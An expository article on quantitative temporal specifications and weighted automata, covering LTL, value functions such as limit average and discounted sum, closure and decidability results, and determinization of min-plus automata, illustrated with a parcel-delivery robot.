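# Quantitative temporal logics and weighted automata: specifications that grade behaviour

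## From pass or fail to a value for each trace

A temporal specification states which events must happen as a system runs, which must never happen, and in what order. Engineers use such specifications to check programs and hardware, to generate controllers automatically, and to train agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error learning from numerical rewards. A classical specification only classifies each behaviour as right or wrong, whereas a quantitative one assigns it a number, so that one behaviour can be better or worse than another. Quantitative specifications combine the visible structure of logical formulas, which reward functions mostly lack, with the many possible values of a reward function. They can be written as weighted automata (finite automata whose transitions carry numbers) or in temporal logics with graded truth values.

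### Traces and formulas

A trace is the sequence that a system produces over time, in which each position holds the labels that are true at that moment. Traces are infinite unless stated otherwise, because many of the systems (such as a server, a traffic light or a patrol robot) have no planned end. Automata theorists call a trace a word.

Take a robot that delivers parcels in a building where part of the floor is wet. The label d marks a position at which the robot completes a delivery, and w marks a position at which it stands on wet floor. Positions count from 0. Three of its possible traces are:

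- **Trace A:** d at 4, 9, 14 and so on, every fifth position; w at 2 only.
- **Trace B:** d at 19, 39, 59 and so on, every twentieth position; w never.
- **Trace C:** d exactly as in A; w at 7, 17, 27 and so on, every tenth position.

The standard language for requirements on traces is linear temporal logic (LTL), which *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) credits to Amir Pnueli. It adds four operators to "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬):

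- **X (next).** X d holds if the robot delivers at position 1. It fails on all three traces.
- **F (eventually).** F w holds if the robot stands on wet floor at some position, now or later. It holds on A and C.
- **G (always).** G ¬w holds if the floor under the robot is dry at every position. Only B satisfies it.
- **U (until).** ¬w U d holds if a delivery comes and every position before it is dry. B and C satisfy it. A does not, because the wet position 2 comes before the first delivery at 4.

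The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds from some position j ≥ 0 and φ holds from every position before j. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ.

Operators can be nested, and two combinations are common. GF d holds if there is a delivery ahead from every position, which means there are infinitely many deliveries. FG ¬w holds if the floor stays dry forever from some position onward. The robot's owner wants regular deliveries and a floor that is never wet, and so writes G ¬w ∧ GF d.

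| Trace | GF d | FG ¬w | G ¬w | G ¬w ∧ GF d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | no | no |

Only B passes. A fails on account of a single position.

### Acceptance on infinite traces

To check a formula mechanically, we translate it into an automaton, which reads a trace position by position and moves from state to state. The path it takes is called a run. A deterministic automaton has one run on each trace, while a nondeterministic automaton may have many and accepts the trace if at least one is accepting. On a finite trace, the last state of the run determines whether it is accepting. A run on an infinite trace has no last state, so acceptance depends on what happens infinitely often.

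The Büchi condition marks some transitions and accepts a run that takes marked transitions infinitely often. For GF d, one state is enough, with a mark on every transition that reads d. The more general parity condition gives every transition a whole number, called its priority, and accepts a run if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, illustrate it with a sequence that eventually repeats 3 6 forever, which is accepting, and one that eventually repeats 3 forever, which is not. The priorities that occur before the repetition starts, even a 7, don't affect whether the sequence is accepting.

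A parity automaton with one state can check FG ¬w ∧ GF d. It gives priority 3 to a position with w, priority 2 to a position with d but not w, and priority 1 to every other position. On trace A the priorities run 1 1 3 1 2 1 1 1 1 2 and so on. The 3 never returns, so the largest recurring priority is 2, which is even, and the automaton accepts. On trace C the 3 returns every ten positions, so the automaton rejects. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic parity automaton, though the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

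### Where traces come from

One model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. A policy chooses each action, possibly based on the whole history. A labelling function maps each state to the labels that hold there, so each path through the MDP yields a trace, and each policy yields a probability distribution over traces. In our example, which tiles are wet might be random.

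In a two-player game, an opponent decides instead of chance. The players move a token along the edges of a graph, and each chooses the next edge at their own vertices. The opponent's interests are exactly opposed to the system's. A policy is usually called a strategy in this setting. The system wins from a vertex if it has a strategy under which every play meets the requirement, whatever the opponent does. If plays carry numbers, the system's value at a vertex is the highest number it can guarantee, which is the supremum over its own strategies of the infimum over the opponent's. The translation into parity automata works for both models. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2016) describes treating the automaton as a game if the environment is hostile and as an MDP if it is random.

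Reinforcement learning usually uses a reward function rather than a formula. The function assigns a number rᵢ to each step i, and the discounted return of a path is r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, a reward at step 10 counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward at step 0. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite, but it also gives early events more weight than late ones, even if the designer does not care when they happen.

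### Quantitative languages

Formulas are functions on traces, and so are returns if the rewards depend only on labels. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010) define a quantitative language in *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* as a function L that assigns a real number to every trace. An ordinary language is a set of traces, which can be written as the function that is 1 on traces in the set and 0 on the rest. Every LTL formula therefore defines a quantitative language. The one for G ¬w ∧ GF d has the value 1 on B and 0 on A and C.

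The maximum of two quantitative languages generalises union, the minimum generalises intersection, and 1 − L generalises complement. The requirement that the specification allow every behaviour of the program becomes the requirement that, on every trace, the program's value is at most the specification's. If the values represent peak power consumption, for example, this means the program never exceeds its power budget.

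These operations match ordinary logic on the values 0 and 1, but so do others. For example, the product xy equals min(x, y) when x and y are each 0 or 1, but at x = y = 0.5 the product is 0.25 and the minimum is 0.5. Anyone writing a specification with more than two values therefore has to choose which operation to use for "and".

Choosing a threshold η turns L back into a Boolean specification, under which a trace is acceptable if its value is at least η. This specification doesn't distinguish between traces whose values fall on the same side of η.

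### Valuing one trace and aggregating over many

A quantitative language grades a single trace, but people usually want a grade for a system, which can produce many traces. Grading a policy therefore also requires a rule that combines the values of all the traces the policy may produce into one number. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, use the expectation, which is the average of the trace values weighted by their probabilities. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for plain LTL, where each trace has value 0 or 1 and the expectation is the probability that the formula holds.

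Both steps can yield a number between 0 and 1, so they are easy to confuse. A delivery robot that scores 0.9 might satisfy the specification completely on nine traces in ten and fail it on the tenth, or it might satisfy it to degree 0.9 on every trace. The expectation is the same in both cases, but the robots behave quite differently, which would matter in a hospital corridor.

Almagor and Kupferman distinguish three ways of grading a system from the values of its traces. The worst-case approach takes the lowest value over all traces. The almost-sure approach takes the highest value that the system guarantees with probability 1, so it ignores traces that are possible but have total probability 0, such as those in which a fair coin, tossed forever, never lands heads. The stochastic approach takes the expected value.

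In their example of a battery controller, changing the aggregation rule reverses the ranking of two controllers, even though the value of each trace stays the same. A device runs for k steps, and each step is, with probability p, a station where the controller may replace the battery. Early replacement is wasteful, so replacement at step t gives the trace the value t/k. If the device passes stations and the controller uses none of them, the value is 0. If there are no stations, the controller could not have done better, and the value is 1. A controller that always replaces at the first station guarantees at least 1/k, which is the best possible worst case, but its expected value goes to 0 as k grows. A controller that waits until halfway and then takes the next station has an expected value that tends to 1/2, but its worst case is 0, since all the stations may lie in the first half. For k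 = 100 and p = 0.1, the expected values are about 0.10 and 0.59.

There are more rules than these three. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) considers two rules for the same measure, the length of the path to a target. One minimises the expected length, and the other requires the path to be short with high probability. The second rule sets a threshold for each trace and uses the probability that a trace meets it. This is often confused with setting a threshold on the average. If every trace of one policy has value 0.5, and the traces of another have value 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, both policies average 0.5 and pass a threshold of 0.5 on the average. But the probability that a trace reaches 0.5 is 1 for the first policy and 1/2 for the second. For this reason, Subramani and colleagues treat a function of the expected return and the expectation of a function on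 traces as separate formalisms.

### What a verdict leaves out, and what a reward leaves out

A Boolean verdict cannot rank two traces that both satisfy the specification. A trace with A's deliveries and no wet floor would satisfy G ¬w ∧ GF d, but so does B, which delivers a quarter as often. Almagor and Kupferman regard this as a crucial drawback for automatic synthesis, which constructs a system directly from its specification. They argue that designers will give up designing by hand only if the algorithm returns systems of comparable quality, which correctness alone does not ensure. *Discounting in LTL* (2014) distinguishes two aspects of quality, a preference for one way of satisfying the formula over another and a preference for shorter delays.

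A Boolean verdict also cannot rank two failures. A stands on wet floor once and C does so forever, but both get 0. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015) starts from the need to distinguish between violations of a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. LTL can separate A from C with the weaker formula FG ¬w, which holds on A and fails on C. But the specifier then has to write that formula and every other useful fallback, and decide how they rank, which amounts to building a graded specification by hand.

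Pass-or-fail verdicts cause practical problems in learning. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, point out that a reward derived from a Boolean formula often arrives only when the formula is completely satisfied, so the agent gets little guidance before then. Alur and colleagues describe a second difficulty, using an MDP with one safe state and two actions. One action never leaves the safe state, and the other leaves it with some tiny probability δ at each step. For the requirement "always stay safe", a policy that repeats the first action has value 1, while a policy that repeats the second has value 0, however small δ is. This is because the exit happens with probability 1 over infinitely many steps, and the safe steps before it earn nothing.

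A scalar reward avoids these problems because it ranks any two traces (ties allowed) and can be given at every step. But the number doesn't show why a trace earned it. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each delivery and −1 for each wet position, without discounting. A total of 7 after an hour may mean seven deliveries on dry floor, or ten deliveries and three wet positions. A gain on one requirement can offset a loss on another, which is called compensation. The designer can keep separate counts, but the learner still maximises the total. With the formula, one can test G ¬w and GF d separately and find which failed. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses objectives much like this robot's, patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles, and warns that reward functions are hard for people to interpret and may not match the true objective. Alur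 and colleagues add that misspecified rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent collects reward through behaviour that nobody wanted.

An ordinary reward function depends only on the latest transition, so it cannot express some tasks. Reward machines, which are finite automata that output rewards, can also take account of the past. But Subramani and colleagues prove that LTL and reward machines can each express a task that the other cannot, so expressive power alone does not favour either one.

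Any quantitative language ranks the robot's three traces, possibly with ties. A has one wet position and C has infinitely many, so A is far better by that count. C is better if we measure the time before the first wet position, since it starts with seven dry positions and A starts with only two. B is never wet, but it makes one delivery in the time that A and C make four. The formula G ¬w ∧ GF d puts B first and leaves A and C tied. An owner who needs frequent deliveries and can tolerate one wet position may well prefer A.

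## How a weighted automaton turns weights into one value

A weighted automaton, whose transitions each carry a rational number called a weight, defines a quantitative language in two steps. A value function turns the sequence of weights along each run into one number, and the value of the trace is the supremum of these numbers over all its runs. If a run r on a trace x takes transitions with weights γ(r) = v₀v₁v₂…, and Val is the value function, then

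L(x) = sup { Val(γ(r)) : r is a run on x }.

Chatterjee and colleagues require every state to have at least one transition for every letter, where a letter is the set of labels at one position. Every trace then has at least one run.

The supremum generalises acceptance by at least one run, because if accepting runs have value 1 and the others 0, the supremum is 1 exactly when some run accepts. Other rules are possible, such as taking the infimum. If lower values are better, the supremum gives a trace the value of its worst run, while the infimum gives it the value of its best. Boker's *Quantitative vs. Weighted Automata* proposes calling models that use the supremum or infimum "quantitative automata" and keeping "weighted automata" for an older algebraic family, based on semirings, that can combine runs by other operations.

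A three-state automaton with the long-run average as its value function computes the truth value of FG ¬w by taking the supremum over its runs. In the start state, every letter has weight 0, and the run either stays or moves to a second state. In the second state, dry positions have weight 1, and a wet position sends the run to a third state, which it never leaves and where every weight is 0. On trace A, whose only wet position is 2, a run that moves to the second state while reading position 2 or later stays there forever and has average 1. Runs that move earlier end in the third state with average 0, and the run that never moves also has average 0, so the supremum is 1. On trace C, every run that moves to the second state meets another wet position within ten steps and ends in the third state, so the value is 0.

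### Five value functions

Chatterjee and colleagues study these functions of an infinite weight sequence v:

- Sup(v) = sup{vₙ : n ≥ 0} is the largest weight that appears anywhere.
- LimSup(v) = lim_{n→∞} sup{vᵢ : i ≥ n} is the largest weight that appears infinitely often.
- LimInf(v) = lim_{n→∞} inf{vᵢ : i ≥ n} is the smallest weight that appears infinitely often.
- LimAvg(v) = liminf_{n→∞} (v₀ + … + vₙ₋₁)/n is the long-run average, or mean payoff.
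- Disc_λ(v) = v₀ + λv₁ + λ²v₂ + … is the discounted sum.

To score the robot's traces, one state is enough, with weight 1 on every position that has a delivery and 0 on the rest. A second one-state automaton can put the weight 1 on wet positions instead, so that low values are good. With λ = 0.9, the scores are:

| Value function | Deliveries: A | B | C | Wet floor: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
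| Sup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LimSup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LimInf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LimAvg | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Discounted sum | 1.60 | 0.15 | 1.60 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.73 |

Sup depends only on which weights occur, and LimSup only on which occur infinitely often. All three traces have infinitely many deliveries, so both functions give them the same score. LimInf gives them all 0 because each has infinitely many positions without a delivery. With weights 0 and 1, LimSup is the Büchi condition, and LimInf is the co-Büchi condition, which requires a run to take only marked transitions from some point on. More weights allow more grades, but the value is always one of the automaton's finitely many weights.

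The limit average and the discounted sum both measure how often something happens, but the discounted sum gives earlier events more weight. A delivers four times as often as B, so its limit average is four times as high. Its discounted sum is more than ten times as high, because B's first delivery comes at position 19 and counts for only about 0.14. The difference is more serious for the wet-floor scores. The limit average gives A the same score as B, as if A had never been on wet floor. The discounted sum ranks C ahead of A, although C is on wet floor forever and A only once, because A's wet position comes early.

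### Prefixes, tails and averages that never settle

A finite prefix never affects the limit average. If we change the first N weights by at most M each, the average over n steps changes by at most NM/n, which goes to 0 as n grows. A robot that delivers nothing for a million steps and then behaves as in trace A still scores 0.2. Even infinitely many events can leave the limit average unchanged if they become rare enough. A robot that stands on wet floor only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has a wet-floor limit average of 0, whereas LimSup gives it 1.

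The running average may also fail to converge, which is why the definition needs a liminf. Suppose that the weights come in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and that the blocks consist alternately of 1s and 0s:

1, 0 0, 1 1 1 1, 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0, …

At the end of each block of 0s, the average is exactly 1/3 (1 of 3, 5 of 15, 21 of 63). At the end of each block of 1s, it is 1, 5/7, 21/31 and so on, tending to 2/3. The liminf version of LimAvg therefore gives 1/3, and the limsup version gives 2/3. If each block is longer than everything before it by a factor that itself keeps growing, the two values are 0 and 1. A specifier who cares about bad stretches should use the liminf, because in this last case the limsup gives the highest value, 1, to a robot that keeps returning to ever longer periods of idleness. The two versions agree on every trace whose weights eventually repeat, including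 A, B and C.

The discounted sum depends almost entirely on the prefix. If all weights lie between 0 and 1, two traces that agree on their first n positions differ in value by at most λⁿ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.9, the weights from position 44 onward together change the value by less than 0.1, out of a maximum of 10.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that if every weight is off by at most ε, the value of any trace is off by at most ε under the first four functions and by at most ε/(1 − λ) under discounting, which is 10ε at λ = 0.9. Even small errors can change which traces meet a threshold. If "acceptable" means a delivery rate of at least 1, raising the weight of a delivery from 1 to 1 + ε admits traces that were excluded before. Small errors have no such effect if the threshold is isolated, meaning that no trace has a value near it.

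### Which classes can express which functions

One class of automata reduces to another if, for every automaton in it, the other class has an automaton that gives the same value to every trace. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, in *Quantitative Languages*, settle this question for every pair of the classes above:

| Class | Other value functions to which it reduces | Does nondeterminism add expressive power? |
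|---|---|---|
| Sup | LimInf, LimSup, LimAvg | no |
| LimInf | LimSup and LimAvg, if nondeterministic | no |
| LimSup | none | yes |
| LimAvg | none | yes |
| Discounted sum | none | yes |

Sup reduces to LimInf, LimSup and LimAvg. After making the automaton deterministic, we store the largest weight seen so far in the state and use it as the weight of each transition. The new weights never decrease and take finitely many values, so they eventually stay constant, and all three functions return that constant. The reduction from LimInf needs nondeterminism. At some point a run fixes a weight v, and from then on it may use only transitions of weight at least v, each of which has its weight replaced by v. The three-state automaton for FG ¬w works this way.

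No deterministic limit-average automaton can replace that three-state automaton. The proof needs only traces without deliveries, where each position is either wet or dry. Suppose a deterministic automaton with n states gives 1 to every trace with finitely many wet positions and 0 to every other trace. From any reachable state, a long dry stretch forces the run into a cycle. If the floor then stays dry forever, the run repeats this cycle, and the value of the trace is the cycle's average weight. Such a trace has finitely many wet positions, so every reachable dry cycle must have average weight 1.

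Now take the trace that repeats j dry positions followed by one wet position. In each block of j + 1 steps, the run spends at most n steps reaching a cycle and at most n on an unfinished cycle at the end, and one more step is wet. The other steps, at least j − 2n of them, go around complete dry cycles with average 1. If no weight is below −β, for some β ≥ 0, the value is at least

(j − 2n − (2n + 1)β)/(j + 1),

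which tends to 1 as j grows. But the trace has infinitely many wet positions for every j, so its value should be 0, which is a contradiction. The nondeterministic automaton escapes this argument because its start state can have a dry cycle with average 0. A trace that stays dry gets its value from a different run.

A similar argument shows that no limit-average automaton, even a nondeterministic one, can express GF d, the robot owner's requirement of infinitely many deliveries. Every cycle without deliveries must have average weight at most 0, or else a trace with finitely many deliveries would get a positive value. If deliveries come only every j positions and j is large, a run spends nearly all its time on such cycles, so its average falls below 1. A one-state LimSup automaton can express GF d, but no LimSup automaton can express the delivery rate, because the rate takes infinitely many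 values.

The discounted-sum class neither contains nor is contained in any of the other classes. A trace that is wet for i positions and then dry forever satisfies FG ¬w. As i grows, its discounted value must approach that of the always-wet trace, which violates the formula, so no discounted-sum automaton can give 1 to all of these traces and 0 to the always-wet one. Conversely, a trace with k deliveries at the start and none afterwards has discounted sum (1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ), which differs for every k. A limit-average automaton has finitely many states, so for some two values of k its runs reach the same set of states after the deliveries. The prefix doesn't affect the limit average, so the two traces get the same value.

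### Combining specifications

Specifiers often write one automaton for each requirement and then combine them. A class is closed under an operation if combining the functions of two of its automata always gives a function that some automaton in the class defines. Chatterjee and colleagues establish the following results, where the complement is 1 − L and both discounted sums use the same λ:

| Class | Max | Min | Complement | Sum |
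|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sup | yes | yes | no | yes |
| LimInf | yes | yes | no | yes |
| LimSup, deterministic | yes | yes | no | yes |
| LimSup, nondeterministic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LimAvg, deterministic | no | no | no | no |
| LimAvg, nondeterministic | yes | no | no | no |
| Discounted sum, deterministic | no | no | yes | yes |
| Discounted sum, nondeterministic | yes | no | no | yes |

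A nondeterministic automaton can compute the maximum of two automata because a run can start in either one, and the supremum over all runs is the larger of the two values. For the sum of two discounted sums, we run both automata side by side and add their weights at each step. The same construction fails for limit averages. In the block sequence above, 1s and 0s each have a rate of 1/3, because the running average for each symbol falls during blocks of the other. The two rates add up to 2/3, but adding the weights step by step gives 1 at every position and hence an average of 1. Swapping 0s and 1s also fails to give the complement, since it yields 1/3 instead of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

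No other deterministic automaton can compute the complement, 1 minus the delivery rate, either. Suppose some automaton did. After any prefix, if the robot delivers at every step from then on, the value must be 0, so the automaton's running average eventually falls below 1/4. If the robot then stops delivering for long enough, the delivery rate also falls below 1/4. Alternating these phases forever gives a trace on which both liminf values are at most 1/4, although they should add up to 1.

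The minimum matters most in practice, because it is the natural "and" for requirements that all have to go well. Suppose the robot serves two wings of the building, delivers to one of them at every step, and its trace should get a high value only if neither wing is neglected. The obvious measure is the lower of the two delivery rates. A limit-average automaton that computed this measure could have no reachable cycle with positive total weight that read only east-wing deliveries, because repeating that cycle forever would give a positive value while the west wing got nothing. The same holds for cycles that read only west-wing deliveries. So on a trace that alternates between equal, very long blocks of east and west deliveries, each block can add at most a fixed amount of weight, however long it is. The automaton's average is then at most slightly above 0, while the lower rate is 1/2, so no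 limit-average automaton can compute this measure.

We can still compute the lower rate for a given trace by evaluating two automata, but we cannot give the combined specification to an algorithm that requires a single limit-average automaton. The specifier can keep the two values separate, use a richer model, or switch to an operation that the class supports. One richer model is the alternating automaton, in which one player resolves some choices to raise the value and an opponent resolves the others to lower it. Boker notes that alternating automata often have better closure properties. For discounted sums, a supported operation is addition, which, unlike the minimum, lets a high value on one requirement offset a low value on another.

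Closure also affects whether we can compare a program with its specification. The inclusion problem is to decide whether L₁ is at most L₂ on every trace, which holds exactly when L₁ + (1 − L₂) never exceeds 1. If a class is closed under sum and complement, one automaton in the class computes this expression, and we only need to check whether its highest value exceeds 1. This check is decidable for all these classes. Nondeterministic limit-average automata lack both closure properties, and their inclusion problem is undecidable.

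### Safety and liveness with numbers

Every violation of an ordinary safety property becomes certain after finitely many steps. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023), which builds on earlier work by Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, extends this idea to properties that assign each trace a value. A quantitative language L is safe if an observer reading a trace step by step can refute every false claim that its value is at least v after finitely many steps. Formally, whenever L(x) < v, the trace x has a finite prefix u such that the supremum of L(uy) over all continuations y is also below v. Co-safety is the same condition for claims that the value is at most v.

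For example, the shortest wait between a request and its grant is safe because once a request has been granted after three ticks, no continuation can raise the minimum above three. The longest wait is co-safe because no continuation can lower the maximum below a wait that has already occurred. No finite observation can refute a lower or upper bound on the average wait.

A discounted sum is both safe and co-safe, because the most that future positions can add shrinks at a known rate. After 18 positions without a delivery on trace B, the observer can refute the claim that the discounted delivery score is at least 1.6, since even a delivery at every later step would bring the score to only about 1.50. With the limit average, every value from 0 to 1 remains possible after every prefix, so the limit-average automaton is live. For the automata here, this means that every prefix has continuations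 whose values reach, or come arbitrarily close to, the automaton's highest value.

Many specifications are neither safe nor live, but Boker and colleagues prove that every quantitative language L is the pointwise minimum of its safety closure and some live function, just as every Boolean property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety closure of L maps each trace to the infimum, over its prefixes u, of the highest value still attainable after u. It is the smallest safe function that is nowhere below L.

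For example, a limit-average automaton can count deliveries until the first wet position and give weight 0 to everything afterwards. It scores 0 on A, 0.05 on B and 0 on C, so it is like a graded version of G ¬w ∧ GF d. Its safety closure is 1 if the floor stays dry forever and 0 otherwise, and the plain delivery rate can serve as the live part. A monitor running alongside the robot can report a failure of the safe part at the first wet position, but no finite observation determines the delivery rate.

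Boker and colleagues also show how to carry out this analysis on automata. Decomposing an automaton takes polynomial time for all the value functions they consider. Checking whether an automaton is live is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but probably more than polynomial time. An automaton is safe exactly when it is equivalent to its own safety closure, but equivalence is undecidable for limit averages. Boker and colleagues instead reduce the safety test to checking whether an automaton gives every trace the same value. They prove that this is decidable and obtain a procedure that needs at most exponential memory.

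Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *QuAK*, present the first software tool for analysing these automata. It supports Sup, Inf (the smallest weight that appears), LimSup, LimInf and both versions of the limit average, but not discounted sums. The tool checks inclusion, safety and liveness, constructs decompositions, and monitors running systems. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (2025) explains how the tool reduces harder problems to easier ones. For instance, to check the safety of a limit-average automaton, QuAK tests whether an automaton is constant, which it reduces to checking whether a LimInf automaton has at least a given value on every trace.

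## Comparing and determinizing weighted automata

We solve the inclusion problem to check whether an implementation ever exceeds the value its specification allows. We may also want to determinize an automaton, that is, find an equivalent one with a single run per trace, because we need this form for MDPs and games.

To find a good policy, we run the automaton alongside the MDP or game. Each state of this product pairs an environment state with an automaton state, and the automaton's weights become payoffs. This works if the labels determine the automaton's next state. A nondeterministic automaton gives a trace the value of its best run on the whole trace, but in a product somebody has to choose the run before the whole trace is known. For example, suppose we use the three-state automaton for FG ¬w and an opponent decides which positions are wet. The opponent can wait until the run has moved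 to the second state, make the floor wet once, and then keep it dry forever. The trace satisfies FG ¬w, but the run has average 0.

### Why the smaller of two counts needs unbounded memory

Much of the theory concerns min-plus automata, also called tropical automata, which read finite traces. The value of a run is the sum of its weights, which are integers here, and the value of a trace is the lowest value of any run on it.

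*Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2025) uses an example automaton with two states and the letters a and b, which could stand for deliveries to the east and west wings of the robot's building. A run starts in either state and stays there. In one state, each a has weight 1 and each b has weight 0, and in the other the weights are swapped. The automaton therefore outputs the smaller of the number of a's and the number of b's.

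After n a's, the run that counts a's has weight n and the run that counts b's has weight 0. The first run can still end with the smaller weight, because another n + 1 b's raise the second to n + 1 and leave the first at n. A deterministic automaton with finitely many states cannot track the difference between the two runs, because it can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a deterministic automaton with k states computed the same function. Two of the traces aⁱ with i from 0 to k, say aᵐ and aⁿ with m < n, would end in the same state. Both have value 0, so the automaton has accumulated weight 0 on each. Reading n b's from the shared state then adds the same amount to both, but aᵐbⁿ should have value m and aⁿbⁿ should have value n.

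We can try to determinize any min-plus automaton by storing a vector of the lowest weights with which a run can reach each state. After each letter, we update the vector, subtract its smallest entry from every entry, and output that amount as the weight of the transition. In the example, the vector starts at (0, 0) and becomes (1, 0) and then (2, 0) after two a's. A following b would make it (2, 1), so we output 1 and store (1, 0). The method fails only if the stored entries grow without limit. If, for some bound B, an entry more than B above the minimum can never lead to the best run, we can delete such entries, and only finitely many vectors remain.

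This leads to an exact criterion. A B-gap witness consists of two words x and y and a state q such that

- after x, the cheapest run to q costs over B more than the cheapest run overall, and
- some cheapest run on the whole of xy passes through q after x.

An automaton is determinizable exactly when, for some B, it has no B-gap witness. In the example, aⁿ and bⁿ⁺¹ give a witness for every B < n. A large gap alone does not prevent determinization, because a deterministic automaton can stop tracking the higher-weight run if it can never become the lowest-weight one.

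### Which comparisons are decidable

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, in *What's Decidable About Weighted Automata?*, map out which questions about min-plus automata an algorithm can answer. With integer weights, the main results are:

| Question about an automaton N | N deterministic | N nondeterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Does some trace cost less than a threshold? | polynomial time | polynomial time |
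| Does every trace cost less than a threshold? | polynomial time | undecidable |
| Does N cost at least as much as a given deterministic automaton on every trace? | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Does N cost at most as much as a given deterministic automaton on every trace? | polynomial time | undecidable |
| Does N equal a given deterministic automaton on every trace? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |

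The third and fourth questions differ because the value N gives a trace is the minimum over its runs on that trace. N's value is at least that of a deterministic automaton D on every trace if no run of N has a lower value than D on the same trace, so a counterexample is one path through the product of the two automata. For N's value to be at most D's, every trace must have some run of N whose value is no higher than D's. A counterexample is then a trace on which every run of N has a higher value than D, and there may be many such runs with very different values.

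For automata that take the supremum over runs, checking that a nondeterministic automaton never exceeds a deterministic one is easier than checking the reverse inequality. This is useful because a program with many possible runs often has to stay below a simple limit.

We can decide whether a nondeterministic weighted automaton N and a deterministic one D give every trace the same value, even though one of the two inequalities is undecidable. We first check that no run of N has a lower value than D gives the same trace. If that holds, we only need to check whether every trace has a run of N whose value equals D's, and an ordinary finite automaton can track such runs.

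Krob proved the undecidability results in 1994 by an algebraic reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman give a more direct proof using counter machines. These are programs with two counters that start at 0 and commands to increase or decrease a counter, test it for zero, jump and halt. No algorithm can decide whether such a program halts with both counters at 0.

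Their automaton reads a purported record of the program's execution, in which each test appears as the jump that the program took. A correct record that halts with both counters at 0 has cost 1, and every other sequence of commands has cost at most 0. Since the automaton takes the minimum, one run that finds an error is enough to bring the cost down. There are three kinds of runs:

- **Order of commands.** This run follows the program text and ends with cost 1 only if each command may follow the one before and the record ends with the first halt.
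- **Jumps taken because x > 0.** This run starts at 1, adds 1 when x increases and subtracts 1 when x decreases, so its cost is always x + 1. At each such jump, it may stop counting and subtract 1. The result is at least 1 if x really was positive and 0 if it was not.
- **Jumps taken because x = 0.** This run counts the other way, so its cost is 1 − x. At each such jump, it may stop with the cost it has, which is at most 0 if x was positive. If it never stops early, it detects a program that halts with x above 0.

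Counter y has its own versions of the last two. For example, consider this program:

1. If x = 0, go to 5; otherwise go to 2.
2. Decrease x.
3. Increase y.
4. Go to 1.
5. Halt.

Since x starts at 0, the true record is "go to 5, halt", with value 1. The false record "go to 2, decrease x, increase y, go to 1, go to 5, halt" follows the program text, so the first kind of run gives it value 1. But a run of the second kind can stop at the first jump with value 1 − 1 = 0, so the false record's value is at most 0.

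An algorithm that could decide whether every trace has value at most 0 would therefore solve the halting problem. The problem is undecidable even if all weights are −1, 0 or 1. Comparing two automata without negative weights is also undecidable, because adding 1 to every weight in both automata raises the value of each trace by its length in both and leaves the comparison unchanged.

Equality of two nondeterministic automata is also undecidable, because A ≤ B on every trace exactly when min(A, B) = A, and a nondeterministic automaton can compute the minimum. Mazowiecki uses this in *Automata and sequences* to reduce comparison and equality to each other.

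*Mean-Payoff Automaton Expressions* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) derives similar results for mean-payoff automata on infinite traces from work by Degorre and co-authors on games with imperfect information. Universality (whether every trace reaches a threshold), inclusion and equivalence are undecidable for nondeterministic mean-payoff automata. A counterexample to universality is a trace on which every run has a value below the threshold. Finding one is like playing a game in which the player picks the letters without seeing the automaton's state and the opponent picks the transitions. Emptiness (whether some trace reaches the threshold) is decidable for nondeterministic automata, since it is enough to find a reachable cycle whose average is high enough, but undecidable for alternating automata.

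When inclusion is undecidable, one can instead check simulation, which requires the specification to match the implementation step by step. Simulation is easier to check and implies inclusion.

### Deciding whether an automaton is determinizable

Deterministic automata are much easier to compare, so it would help to know when a weighted automaton has a deterministic equivalent. Mohri raised this question for min-plus automata in the 1990s and answered it for unambiguous automata, which have at most one accepting run on each trace. Others extended the answer to automata with a bounded number of runs, and later to those where the number grows polynomially with trace length. The general problem remained open for about thirty years, until Almagor and colleagues proved it decidable in a 2026 SODA conference paper.

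Their algorithm runs two searches in parallel. The first tests each deterministic automaton for equality with the given one, a problem the table above lists as decidable, and stops if the given automaton is determinizable. The second looks for a finite proof that the gaps are unbounded, and stops if the given automaton is not determinizable. One of the searches must eventually stop, but the termination proof gives no bound on how long this takes.

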